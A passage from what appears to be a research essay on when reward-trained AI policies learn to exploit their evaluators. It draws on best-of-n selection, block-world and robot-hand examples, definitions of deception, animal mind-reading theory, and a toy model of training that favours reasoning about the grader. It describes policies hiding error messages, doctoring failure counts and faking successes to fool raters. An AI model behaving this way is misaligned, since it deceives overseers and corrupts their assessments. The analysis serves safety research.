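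A tabular learner could find this trick. It stores an estimate of future reward for every combination of board and move. After each move, it shifts the estimate for that move towards the reward it just received plus the highest estimate for the next board. When a block is in the bottom row, more reward tends to follow because the session continues, so the estimates for those boards rise, and then the estimates for the moves that lead to them. The table would be large, since one robot and up to six blocks can occupy the 35 squares in about 59 million ways, and random moves might take a long time to produce the trick often enough for the learner to pick it up. But the table would contain only boards, moves and estimates of reward. The camera isn't on the board, so the learner would have no view model either.

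A JavaScript version of the block world used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the same numbers from the contents of the squares. It gave a reward with probability 0.8 for each block in the hole. Within about 3,000 actions the network seemed to have learned to push a block in, and by about 30,000 it seemed to push a block into the bottom row first. The programmer cautioned that it was hard to tell what the network was "thinking". It might have formed some representation of lines of sight, which a table cannot do. The table is therefore the clearer existence proof, although it rests on an argument about how such learners work rather than on a reported run.

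### Selection without learning

An exploit can also appear when the policy learns nothing. In *best-of-n sampling*, a developer draws *n* answers from a language model, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights.

Suppose one answer in 100 supports its claims with an invented citation, and the grader, which can't check citations, scores every such answer above every honest one. The chance that the highest-scoring of n answers contains an invented citation is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 1% for a single sample, 15% for the best of 16, 63% for the best of 100 and 99% for the best of 500, although the model still invents citations in only one answer in 100. If the developer switches to a grader that overrates long answers, selection will favour long answers from the same model. The model cannot be representing either grader, because it has received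 no information from them. In the larger system of model and selection step, only the grader tracks approval.

A common measure of how far selection moves the output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible answer, take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, and average this over the answers that selection returns. For best-of-*n*, many papers give the result as

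log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

which is 0.19 for *n* = 2, 1.84 for 16, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000, in natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper bound. They give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most make that answer certain, a shift of log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as *n* rises. The formula is nearly exact if the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the *n* samples. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) argues that this usually holds for language models, since any particular long answer is so improbable. Under the same idealisation, the selected answer outscores a fresh one from the model with probability *n*/(*n*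 + 1), or 99% for the best of 100. This is a victory by the grader's score, and with a grader that rewards invented citations it may well be a defeat by any other standard.

A developer can reduce the damage without changing the model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer version of the method, which favours high scores without always taking the highest. A strong preference for high scores is best if the score is accurate, but if the score contains errors, strengthening that preference magnifies them as well as raising the achievable true reward, so an intermediate preference works best for a given *n*.

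Selecting the best of *n* answers also cannot make any answer more than *n* times as likely as it was. This follows from the formula that Beirami and colleagues derive for the selected distribution. If the model produces some exploit once in a million answers, the best of 100 will contain it at most once in 10,000 selections.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have that ceiling, because each round of updates changes the policy that generates the next round's samples. It otherwise resembles selection. Developers often train a language model to raise its reward while penalising drift from the original model. In the exact solution to this problem, quoted by Beirami and colleagues, each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and the results are scaled to add up to one. The rater's beliefs affect this solution only through the reward.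 But training has to build the preference for well-rewarded answers into the policy's weights, so that it persists without a grader to choose among answers. The policy must therefore contain something that distinguishes these answers from the rest. A map from features to approval can do this as well as a model of the rater's beliefs, provided it picks out the same answers.

### Where blind search stops

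Training can reinforce an exploit only after it has occurred. In the JavaScript block world, the robot starts directly above a block, and three moves down push that block into the hole. A robot that chooses among four directions at random makes those three moves with probability (1/4)³, so it takes 64 tries on average. An exploit that needs *k* particular steps, each with probability 1/4, takes about 4ᵏ tries. At 1,000 tries a second, ten steps would take about 17 minutes and twenty about 35 years.

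The network seemed to have learned the first part of the camera trick after 30,000 actions, though by this count the trick should be nearly out of reach. One way to get two blocks into the hole takes eleven moves from the start, and 4¹¹ is about 4.2 million. The network probably learned the first part so early because the reward for the first block splits the search into shorter parts. Once the robot reliably pushes that block down its column, it needs only a four-move detour (left, down, up, right) between the second and third pushes to put another block in the bottom row, in front of the camera. A robot moving at random makes those four moves once in 256 tries. The first block then goes in as usual, but the session continues for up to 1,000 moves in total, which leaves plenty of time to push in a second block by accident.

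Partial rewards generally have this effect. Suppose each of ten steps brings a little more reward, and the policy keeps each step once it has learned it. The search then takes about four tries per step, or 40 in all, instead of a million. Even a single reward at the halfway point reduces the total to about 2,000. The robot hand hardly needed to search, because random movement sometimes made it cover the ball. Covering more of the ball probably made it look more like a firm grip.

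Optimisation can also miss a blind spot. Suppose that the assistant in the terminal hides an error message, but the log ends with a count of failed commands. A rater who notices that the count doesn't match the messages will mark the session down, perhaps below one that shows the failure openly. To get a better rating, the assistant would have to hide the message and alter the count in the same session, but training discourages each step on its own. These penalties make the full exploit harder for blind search to find.

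The strength of this protection depends on how the policy tends to behave before training. The figure of 1/4 is for a robot that has learned nothing. A language model that has read many accounts of people covering their tracks might take each step of a cover-up with probability 0.9 once it has begun, in which case it would complete all ten steps in about 35% of attempts. It could produce a long exploit in its first week of training, with hardly any search and no information about this rater.

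This limits what anyone can infer from a long exploit. If a policy that started out acting randomly found one with ten unrewarded steps within 5,000 tries, blind search would be a poor explanation, since its chance of success was about 0.5%. Something must have guided the policy, and that could have been a belief model, but it could also have been partial rewards that the developers overlooked, or a view model with enough planning ability to work out how to get behind an obstacle.

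### Definitions of deception

Whether the assistant in the terminal deceives its rater depends partly on the definition of deception. Park and colleagues define deception by its effects, as the regular production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Lang and colleagues base deceptive inflation on this definition, using a rise in the rater's overestimation to represent the false beliefs and a rise in perceived return to represent the pursuit. The pursuit is then a fact about what training maximises, which holds even if the policy is only a table of states and actions. Emmons told Filan that this was deliberate, and that the definition is "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes". It covers a robot that has learned by trial and error to do things that leave people with worse beliefs.

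A definition by effects can include innocent behaviour. In the same conversation, Emmons imagined a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of a person, who somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. The person now greatly overestimates the robot, though it has done nothing sly. Emmons answered that the definition fits ordinary usage best when an optimisation process produced the behaviour. Training would not reinforce door-opening unless the mistaken belief earned approval, and if it did, the robot would keep opening the door. A history of selection therefore rules out luck, as intention does in humans and as Bennett's scheme does for apes and monkeys, but it doesn't show that the robot relied on the person's mistake.

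Judging deception by its effects also requires a baseline. A policy that stands still leaves its owner ignorant of the name on page 79 of the phone book, which another policy might have read out, but few people would call that deceptive. Lang and colleagues compare policies with the truly best one, which restricts the comparison to facts that matter for the task. As Filan pointed out, a policy that causes false beliefs then doesn't count as deceptive if the best policy would have caused even more of them.

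Other definitions require intent. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2023) defines deception within structural causal games, which are diagrams of how agents' decisions affect each other and what each agent gains. On this definition, an agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to hold a false belief that it does not hold itself. Roughly, an agent brings about a result intentionally if the result is part of its reason for acting, so that it could just as well have done something else if the result had been guaranteed anyway. This is closer to Bennett's question about whether Agent relied on the route through Patience's mind. It also makes deception harder to establish, because one has to attribute beliefs and aims to the policy as well as to the rater.

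Two people who have read the assistant's policy table can agree that the assistant hides errors, that this misleads the rater, that training favoured hiding errors because it misleads the rater, and that nothing in the table represents the rater. If they still disagree about whether the assistant deceives, they disagree about what "deceive" means. That can matter, for instance in a law that prohibits deceptive systems, but no experiment on the assistant would settle it. Whether a less transparent policy relies on what its rater believes is a factual question that an experiment can address, as when the visitor told the cleaning robot's rater about the crumbs.

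## When a model of the evaluator's beliefs costs less than separate rules

The assistant that hides its error messages has one kind of rater, one log and a few decisions to make, so a short table of states and actions is enough. When evaluators and their circumstances vary, an assistant needs more rules. Past some point, a single internal variable that tracks what the evaluator believes is easier to learn and store than the rules it replaces. Both the argument for this and the main objection to it come from research on animal minds.

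### Counting links

Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, starts from the premise that an animal can recognise a rival's state of mind only from the rival's behaviour and surroundings. Mind-reading must therefore be a special kind of behaviour-reading. He argues that behaviour-reading becomes mind-reading when the animal uses an *intervening variable*, a single internal state that depends on many cues and influences many behaviours.

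Thirst is the usual example of such a variable, and Sober refers readers to Whiten's discussion of it. A rat becomes thirsty after hours without water, after eating dry food or after an injection of salt solution. It then drinks more, presses a lever for water more often and tolerates more quinine, which is bitter, in the water. A theory that links each of these three causes directly to each of the three effects needs nine links, while one that places thirst between them needs six, three leading in and three leading out.

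An animal that predicts its rivals has the same choice. It can link each cue that a rival knows about some food directly to each of its own possible responses, or it can link all the cues to one shared variable and let its responses depend on that. With *N* cues and *M* responses, separate rules need *N* × *M* links and a shared variable needs *N* + *M*.

| Cues × behaviours | Separate rules | Shared variable | Shared variable with a set-up cost of 50 |
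|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 2 | 52 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 4 | 54 |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 16 | 66 |
| 9 × 9 | 81 | 18 | 68 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 20 | 70 |

Ignoring the work of setting up the variable, separate rules and a belief variable need the same number of links when there are two cues and two behaviours. With ten of each, the rules need five times as many. Adding an eleventh cue then takes ten new rules but only one new link to the variable.

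But the variable is unlikely to be free. The animal has to discover which cues belong together and how they combine. The best candidates for mind-reading are large-brained primates and birds of the crow family, which would be odd if any small brain could save resources by forming the variable. Suppose that setting it up costs as much as 50 links. Separate rules are then still slightly cheaper at eight by eight, with 64 links against 66, but at nine by nine they need 81 against 68. For a set-up cost *C*, the shared variable is cheaper when *N* × *M* > *N* + *M* + *C*, which rearranges to

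(*N* − 1) × (*M* − 1) > *C* + 1.

With two behaviours and a set-up overhead of 50, the variable becomes worthwhile at 53 cues. With one behaviour the left side is zero, so the variable is never worthwhile, however many cues there are. *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (Sober, 2018) makes a parallel point about evidence. Data on how often a stimulus leads to one response cannot show whether an intervening variable lies between them, but data on two responses sometimes can. A policy whose only exploit is hovering in front of a ball would gain nothing from the variable, and an observer would have trouble finding out whether the policy had one.

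The table of rules must also have the right form for a shared variable to replace it. In the simplest case, cue *i* raises the variable by *aᵢ*, and the variable drives behaviour *j* with strength *bⱼ*, so the cue affects the behaviour by *aᵢ* × *bⱼ*. If the cues have strengths 1 and 3 and the behaviours 2 and 4, the four effects are 2, 4, 6 and 12. If good performance requires 5 instead of 12, no single variable of this kind can produce the table, and the policy needs an exception or a second variable. An evaluator's belief tends to produce tables of the right form, because what the evaluator sees, hears or remembers affects the mark only through what the evaluator believes.

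### A robot hand with several cameras

OpenAI's robot hand had one known trick and, as far as anyone has reported, one fixed camera. By Whiten's count, it needs one link for a rule, but two links plus the set-up for a variable that represents the evaluator's beliefs.

Raters might watch a successor from one of six camera positions, and there might be four kinds of rater. One kind sees only the clip, another knows how to judge depth from the white lines, a third receives readings from pressure sensors in the fingers, and a fourth has heard from a colleague that the hand is often empty. The policy's inputs include the camera position and the kind of rater, which makes ten cues. Five behaviours depend on them: where the hand hovers, whether it closes its fingers, how long it keeps still, whether it rises as if lifting something, and whether it tries to grasp the ball instead of faking it.

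If each cue acts independently, separate rules need 50 links and the shared variable needs 65, counting 50 for set-up. With two more camera positions and two more kinds of rater, separate rules would need 70 and the shared variable 69. But the cues probably don't act independently, since a rater who can read the white lines is harder to fool only from positions where the lines are visible. If each of the 24 combinations of camera position and rater needs its own rules, separate rules need 120 links. The shared variable still needs 65, provided the 50 for set-up covers combining the cues.

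A third design, between these two, uses a view model to handle the six camera positions, which matter only through geometry. It needs six links for the cameras, plus 20 rules for what each kind of rater requires for each of the five behaviours, given what is in view. The total is 26 links plus those for the geometry, much of which the hand needs for reaching anyway. This design therefore needs fewer links than the belief model if the geometry takes fewer than 39. Extra cameras thus make it useful for a policy to model lines of sight, but a belief model is worthwhile only if the raters also vary in ways that lead them to different conclusions from the same picture.

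### Why fewer parameters can predict better

A simpler model of others can predict them better, as Clatterbuck (2015) argues in *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models*. This offers a reason for a large neural network to form a shared variable. Saving space may seem a weak reason, because the network has room for 120 links or for 120,000.

Her argument builds on Sober's use of *model selection*, the part of statistics that compares models of different complexity. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved that, under fairly general assumptions, one can estimate how well a model will predict new data by

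log Pr(data | best fit) − *k*,

where "best fit" means the model with its adjustable parameters set to make the existing data as probable as possible, and *k* is the number of those parameters. More parameters improve the fit to old data, but part of the improvement comes from fitting accidents that won't recur. Subtracting *k* corrects for this.

Sober applies the formula to Brian Hare and colleagues' experiments with subordinate and dominant chimpanzees. One model has two parameters: the probability that the subordinate takes the food if it believes the dominant saw it, and the probability if it believes the dominant did not. A rival model leaves out beliefs about seeing and uses six parameters: one pair for opaque barriers, one for transparent barriers and one for whether the dominant was present when the experimenter placed the food. To get a better score despite its four extra parameters,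 the rival must make the observed data at least e⁴, or about 55, times as probable. Six parameters may be too few, since Fletcher and Carruthers found that one well-known sceptical account needs at least nine behaviour rules to cover the chimpanzee experiments of its time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024).

These parameters belong to the scientist's model of the chimpanzee. Sceptics had argued that a mind-reading chimpanzee must first pick up the same observable cues as a behaviour-reading one, and that attributing mental states therefore adds a step without changing what the animal can predict. Clatterbuck thinks Sober's argument doesn't answer this "logical problem". She applies the selection criteria to the chimpanzee's own model of other chimpanzees. An animal that predicts its rivals with fewer adjustable parameters is less likely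 to mistake accidents for regularities, so it will tend to do better in new situations.

Modeling the evaluator's beliefs could help a policy estimate more accurately how often its tricks work, by letting it pool evidence across them. Suppose a cleaning robot has tried ten methods of hiding crumbs, four times each, and each method really fools the rater 80% of the time. If the robot keeps ten separate rules, it estimates each success rate from four tries, with a typical error of 20 percentage points. If it treats all ten methods as cases of "the rater won't find out", it can pool the 40 tries, and its typical error drops to about 6 points. Pooling does less well if some methods work better than others, but it still gives more accurate estimates on average until the true rates vary by roughly the typical error of a separate estimate, here about 20 points.

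With 100 tries for each hiding place, however, a separate estimate is off by only 4 points, so even fairly small differences between the places make separate rules more accurate. In Akaike's formula, too, the advantage of a better fit grows with the amount of data while the penalty for each parameter stays the same. A chimpanzee might compete for food in a particular way a few dozen times in its life, but a simulated robot can make millions of attempts, so Clatterbuck's argument gives little reason for the robot to pool the cases it meets often. The argument still applies to rare cases, and especially to new ones. The robot has no data for a separate rule about an eleventh hiding place, but if it recognises the place as one where the rater won't find out, it can use what it learned from the other ten.

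### Whether "detected" would do as well as "believes"

Both arguments favour a shared variable but leave open what it stands for. In *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, Hoffman (2003) accepts that intervening variables make complex networks more efficient but doubts that this settles Whiten's original question. He observes that, at every level of sophistication, a behavioural explanation can replace the one in terms of minds.

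The philosophers Robert Lurz and Kristin Andrews have each proposed a non-mental variable that could unify the separate behaviors. Lurz's is *direct line of gaze*. A chimpanzee covers a fearful grin with its hand, dodges behind a rock, or goes for food that a barrier hides from its rival. It could group these as cases where something is out of the rival's direct line of gaze, without thinking about what the rival sees. This is close to Bennett's physical notion of line of sight, but it also serves as an intervening variable, so it replaces as many separate rules as a mental variable would.

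A rule about a competitor's line of gaze doesn't explain why chimpanzees also avoid making noise, though. In experiments by Alicia Melis and colleagues, chimpanzees preferred to steal food through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one, and through a quiet trapdoor rather than a noisy one. Sober suggested that a mind-reader would connect the two tasks, since the competitor might notice the theft in both, while a behaviour-reader would have learned two unrelated habits. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, replies that a behaviour-reader could connect them through *detection*, meaning responsiveness to whether some feature is present. Detection doesn't require a mind, since litmus paper detects acid. A chimpanzee that got food when it kept out of sight, and again when it suppressed its food call, could learn that it succeeds when its rivals don't detect it.

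Andrews adds that the mind-reader and the behaviour-reader would learn from the same experiences. The mind-reader would learn from them that seeing and hearing both lead to noticing, and the behaviour-reader would learn that both lead to detection. They would therefore have the same number of learned connections, and Akaike's penalty would be the same for both. In Whiten's terms, there are *N* + *M* links whether the middle variable stands for "believes" or "detected".

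This seems correct, and it limits what any argument from economy can establish. But the non-mental variable doesn't necessarily take less computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that computing another animal's line of gaze means tracing a line from its eyes to an object or obstacle, and that the philosopher Cameron Buckner considers such computations as demanding as theory of mind.

Penn and Povinelli, two of the best-known sceptics about animal mind-reading, conceded in 2007 that some variables of this sort would be enough. In a passage Andrews quotes, they accept that an animal would be postulating a mental-state variable if it could group together perceptually different patterns of behaviour that result from the same cognitive state. Andrews infers that what the variable is about matters less than whether it organises the animal's responses in this way. On her view, an animal's knowledge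 of behavioural regularities can itself be knowledge of mental states.

In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) judge that their experiments on ravens met this standard. Ravens hide food and guard it from other ravens. Each bird first learned to look through a peephole to find food that a person was hiding in the next room. It later hid its own food while a loudspeaker in that room played the sounds of another raven. Nine ravens finished hiding their food sooner when the peephole was open than when nobody could look in, and they returned less often to improve the hiding place. They behaved much as they did when a rival could watch through a window, although there was no rival whose gaze they could follow. But as a group they did not reliably choose the parts of the room out of view of the open peephole.

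The ravens probably grouped different situations under one internal state. "Somebody could see this from there" adequately describes that state, so it is closer to a view model than to a belief model. Penn and Povinelli's concession may settle whether such an animal counts as a mind-reader, but a developer who wants to predict how a policy will respond to a misinformed rater needs to distinguish view models from belief models.

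### When the evaluator's information is out of date

Before a cleaning session, a rater walks through the flat and sees that the rug in the hall is spotless, but doesn't look into the study. No camera covers either room. The robot knows all this and has crumbs to get rid of. A view model gives it no reason to prefer either room, since both are out of sight. A belief model shows that the hall is safer, because the rater already thinks it is clean but has no opinion about the study and may go and check.

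This case has the same structure as the false-belief task. The rug has changed since the rater last saw it, and the robot can exploit the difference only if some part of it tracks what the rater last saw. Butterfill and Apperly's "registrations" would be enough. The robot would record that the hall rug was clean when the rater last encountered it, and would not change that record when it drops the crumbs there.

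Such a record counts as a minimal belief model, although sceptics can say that it is still a matter of behaviour. A contributor to the symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind" objects that an animal can track registration itself from combinations of behavioural and situational cues. That may be true, but it doesn't affect how the robot behaves.

Separate rules could also handle the hall rug, or any finite list of cases, but the list grows quickly. If ten changes happen in the flat and the rater may or may not witness each one, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns of what the rater has witnessed. In the worst case, rules that work directly from the history need an entry for every pattern. A belief model needs one entry for each object and one updating rule, which overwrites an object's entry if the rater witnesses a change to it and otherwise leaves the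 entry as it was.

Registrations don't cover every kind of false belief. In the robot hand example, the rater was looking straight at the scene and nothing had changed since, but the rater misinterpreted the picture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, minimal theory of mind cannot represent the different ways an object may appear to someone. The concepts "detected" and "in the line of gaze" don't help either, because the empty hand was in full view.

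With one camera and one kind of rater, the physical variable "the hand overlaps the ball in the picture" is enough. It stops working when some raters can judge depth from the white lines, because they see the same overlap and reach a different conclusion. It also fails for a rater who has heard from a colleague that the hand is empty. A policy could add variables for what the rater has learned to notice, has heard from others and is likely to infer. As it adds them, its non-mental variables together come to respond to everything that changes the rater's belief and to nothing else. Whether to call them a model of the rater's beliefs is then mostly a question of naming.

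### Evaluators who learn from being fooled

The evaluators discussed so far differ from one another but don't change in response to the policy. According to an informal argument from poker, when evaluators do change in response, only a policy that models its target can keep deceiving it.

Suppose Bob wants Alice to fold in poker when she has the better hand. He might act confident whenever his cards are bad. This works once or twice, but Alice sees his cards after each hand and soon connects the confidence with bad cards. He might instead rely on a complicated intuition about when she is ready to fold. Alice may never work out what he is doing, but she can see that she is losing. She then changes how she makes decisions, and his intuition stops working. Or he might keep a model of Alice that predicts how she responds to what she sees. When she learns something new, he can give the model the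 same information and predict how she will play next, so the model stays useful as she changes. This assumes that the two play repeatedly and that Alice gets information Bob doesn't control, such as who won each hand.

A poker player can bluff profitably without modeling the opponent's beliefs. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot, one round of betting remains, and Bob, who holds the winning hand half the time, knows whether he has it. He bets 100 chips with every winning hand and with a randomly chosen half of his losing hands, so one bet in three is a bluff. If Alice calls, she wins 200 chips a third of the time and loses 100 two-thirds of the time, which averages out to zero. If she folds, she also gets zero. Bob averages 75 chips either way, compared with 50 if he never bluffed and she folded to every bet. Alice gains nothing even if she knows his rule, which depends on the pot and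 the size of the bet.

Something similar could happen with the cleaning robot. Suppose that looking behind the sofa takes the rater one minute, and that finding hidden crumbs there is worth 20 minutes of their time. A rater who checks only when the expected benefit outweighs the effort won't look as long as the robot hides crumbs in fewer than one session in 20. If training penalizes the robot whenever the rater finds crumbs, the robot might settle near that rate by trial and error, without any variable for what the rater suspects.

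Bob's fixed rule doesn't let him exploit Alice's particular weaknesses, such as folding too often after a big loss. For that he needs a method that adapts as her play changes. This could be a rule with a longer memory, such as "after she catches two bluffs, stop bluffing for ten hands", or a model that uses the hands played so far to predict whether she will call. Such a model represents her behaviour and need not include her beliefs. Even a good model of Alice goes wrong if she learns something that Bob doesn't know about, or if she deliberately plays erratically.

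Bob can also simply learn a new trick each time an old one fails. The poker argument allows for this, and claims only that he loses his advantage for a while. That makes the value of a model a question of cost. Suppose that a policy needs 50,000 training samples to learn a model of its evaluator. Each time the evaluator changes, a policy without the model needs 5,000 samples to find a new exploit, and a policy with the model needs 500. After *n* changes, the totals are

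without the model: 5,000 × *n*
with the model: 50,000 + 500 × *n*.

After eleven changes, the policy without the model has used 55,000 samples and the policy with it has used 55,500. After the twelfth, the totals are 60,000 and 56,000, so the model has saved samples overall. If the model only halves the number of samples needed to relearn after each change, to 2,500, it takes twenty-one changes to produce a saving. A developer who repairs the grader three times in a training run makes far fewer changes than either case requires. But if a policy has to please a different rater every day and can tell them apart, each new rater may also count as a change.

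### A theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can recover this model from the agent's choices.

The recovery works by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose someone wants to know how likely the agent thinks a certain push is to move a block. They let it choose between two goals for 100 pushes, either moving the block at most *k* times or moving it more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If its choice switches when *k* is around 70, it is acting as though each push has about a 70% chance of success. Repeating this for every state and action yields an approximate model of the whole environment. The better the agent performs and the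 longer the goals it can handle, the more accurate the model must be.

If this theorem applied to evaluators, a capable enough policy would need a model of its rater, but the theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic, succeeds at a large class of goals and observes the full state of its environment. The robot may observe the camera, the log and perhaps the mark, but it never observes the rater's belief. If that belief is part of the environment's state, the robot doesn't observe the full state and the theorem doesn't apply. The state could instead be defined as everything the robot has observed so far. The theorem then guarantees a model of how such histories lead to later observations, including marks, and a large enough map from features to approval could serve as the part that predicts marks.

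*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and to environments they can only partly observe. This removes the formal obstacle, but it doesn't settle what a hidden variable in the recovered model represents. If "the rater believes the carpet is clean" and "the rater has been looking at bare carpet" lead to the same observations whatever the robot does, none of its choices can show which one it is tracking, which is a form of Andrews's objection.

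The theorem also assumes that the agent can pursue many goals. A policy trained only to raise approval has a single goal, so the theorem does not show that it has a model of anything. A general-purpose assistant comes closer to meeting the assumption. Its users may ask it to reassure one person, correct another's misunderstanding and keep a birthday party secret from a third. To do all of these well, it has to predict how people's beliefs will change, which requires much more than a link from features to approval. Even then, the proof shows that a model can be recovered from the agent's choices across many goals, but not that the agent uses this model when it is trying to please a rater.

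### What moves the threshold

The amount of set-up makes the largest difference in these calculations, and the figures of 50 links and 50,000 samples suit a policy that starts from nothing, as the robot hand's did. A language model has already learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing before it is trained on approval. People in that writing lie, keep secrets and look for things where they left them, so a variable for what somebody believes helps to predict the next word. Whether the model has formed such a variable has to be tested by experiment. If it has, most of the set-up is already done, for reasons unrelated to its rater.

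Training then only has to connect the variable to the rater and to the behaviour it rewards. If that takes five links instead of 50, separate rules still need fewer links with three cues and three behaviours (9 against 11), but more with four of each (16 against 13). If it takes 2,000 samples instead of 50,000, the belief model needs fewer samples at the first change of evaluator (2,500 against 5,000). A belief model can therefore need fewer links or samples than separate rules even when raters aren't especially varied or quick to learn. However, training still has to find the connection, and it will strengthen whichever exploit it finds first.

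The advantage of a belief model over separate rules also depends on whether the evaluator has beliefs, which test scripts and reward models do not. Representing human beliefs might help the policy predict the scores of a reward model trained on human judgements, but only to the extent that the reward model copies the raters' mistakes. For errors that only the reward model makes, such as overrating long answers, the policy would do better with a rule about length or a model of what the reward model scores highly.

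## When training favours reasoning about the grader over local habits

Counting links compares finished policies, but reinforcement learning has to build a policy from things the model already does some of the time. Training can therefore miss the way of thinking that would be most efficient in the end, because the model uses it too rarely at the start.

This is easier to study in language models than in robot hands, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant on exercises and scores its work with hidden tests. In most attempts, the assistant relies on habits that suit the exercise, such as checking for leap years when a program handles dates. In one attempt in a thousand, it first works out what the tests are likely to check. If these attempts score better, training makes this *grader reasoning* more common. But the other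 999 attempts also teach the assistant about dates, so grader reasoning may soon add little to its score.

### A race between two skills

*Physics of RL*, a forum post, turns this race into a mathematical toy model. For each kind of task, or *environment*, it divides a model's attempts into those with grader reasoning and those without. The average reward is then

average reward = *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *L*,

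where *p* is the propensity to reason about the grader, *S* is the average reward of attempts that include such reasoning, and *L* is the average reward of attempts that don't. The post calls *L* the local skill, because it comes from habits that may be of no use in another environment. The difference *S* − *L* is the skill gap.

All three quantities change during training. The propensity rises as long as the skill gap is positive. How fast each skill improves depends on its *learnability*, which is fixed, and on how many attempts use it. At a propensity of 0.1%, local habits therefore get 999 times as much practice as grader reasoning. Either skill can eventually reach a perfect score, so a model can master the environment without ever thinking about reward. In the extreme case, it memorises a good action for every situation, like the table that hid error messages.

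Training in a single environment can favour reasoning about the grader over local habits in two ways. The reasoning may start out more successful and become common before the habits catch up. Or it may start with no advantage but improve fast enough, once the model tries it, to overtake them.

Adding environments changes the competition between grader reasoning and local habits through *transfer*, the amount by which training in one environment affects another. A model that learns to think about the tests in date exercises may also do so in sorting exercises, where knowing about leap years doesn't help. The toy model has separate transfer strengths for the propensity, for skill at grader reasoning and for local skill. If all environments are alike and equally connected, the equations have the same form as for a single environment, except that the effective learnabilities grow with the number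 of environments.

The main result concerns a model that starts with a positive skill gap and whose propensity transfers well while its local skills hardly transfer. The *critical diversity* is the smallest number of environments for which grader reasoning dominates after training. It rises as the initial propensity falls. The relation is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in initial propensity multiplies the critical diversity by about the same factor.

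The relation also appeared in simulations where environments differed in starting skill and learnability, and where transfer between two environments depended on their similarity. The simulations used up to 10,000 environments, scattered in three different ways. Because the distances were rescaled to give a chosen critical diversity at one reference point, only the slopes of the resulting lines mean much. The simulations involved no language model, so the result is a hypothesis about training.

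### How many environments it takes

A simpler calculation shows why diversity helps. It is illustrative and leaves out most of the toy model. The *log-odds* of grader reasoning are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at even odds and −6.9 at a propensity of 0.1%. Let the log-odds grow at a rate equal to the skill gap. The gap is 0.2 at first and shrinks at a rate of 0.1 as the local habits improve, so after time *t* it is 0.2 × exp(−0.1*t*). However long training lasts, one environment then supplies at most

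0.2 / 0.1 = 2

units of growth, well short of the 6.9 needed. If several environments share the propensity but not the local habits, their contributions add up.

| Environments | Growth available | Final share of attempts with grader reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 5% |
| 3 | 6 | 29% |
| 4 | 8 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 96% |

The skill gap in each environment is the same in every row. But the assistant has to relearn the local habits in each environment, while any increase in its propensity to reason about the grader carries over from one environment to the next.

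The table assumes that the assistant practises in every environment at full speed. If the environments have to take turns, four of them still supply 8 units, but four times as slowly. Growth then can't exceed 0.2 per unit of time, so a run shorter than about 35 units of time won't reach even odds, however varied it is.

Transfer between the local habits has a larger effect. Suppose a tenth of every local improvement carries over to each of the other environments. Reaching even odds then takes five environments instead of four. If three tenths carry over, no number of environments is enough, because the total growth cannot exceed 2/0.3, or about 6.7. Programming has many habits that transfer, such as reading the specification twice. One commenter on *Physics of RL* observed that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with reward. Varied training favours anything useful in many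 environments, so reasoning about the grader has to compete with all these habits and skills.

The simple calculation does not reproduce the straight line. A start of one in a million requires 13.8 units, which seven environments can supply, so dividing the propensity by a thousand less than doubles the number of environments needed. This happens because the log-odds grow at the full skill gap however rarely the reasoning occurs. In a real training run, a pattern can earn reward only when the model produces it. If the log-odds instead follow the slope of the average reward, the growth rate is multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.001 for a 0.1% start. Reaching even odds then takes 55 environments from a 1% start, 507 from 0.1% and 5,009 from 0.01%, which is very nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

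The same starting model needs either 4 environments or 507, depending on one factor in the update rule. More diversity helps in both versions, but neither number predicts how many environments a real training run would need.

### Costs, foresight and shared skills

*Physics of RL* leaves out penalties on long reasoning, although reasoning about the grader takes time and text. If this reasoning lowers reward by 0.05 per attempt in the simple calculation, its net advantage in each environment disappears after about 14 units of time, having supplied 0.81 units of growth instead of 2. Reaching even odds then takes nine environments. If training continues, the penalty outweighs the shrinking advantage and grader reasoning becomes rare again. A developer who looked only at the finished model might never learn that grader reasoning had been more common earlier in training.

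One commenter wanted the model to include a different factor, the effort of learning each skill. If grader reasoning works everywhere and local skills don't, the commenter argued, training should settle on grader reasoning regardless of its initial propensity, because it earns the same reward with less learning. This applies the economy argument from link counting to training. The commenter also gave a case that points the other way. If grader reasoning works only on top of the local skills, the trained model still has to learn them all, and may do better to improve them further.

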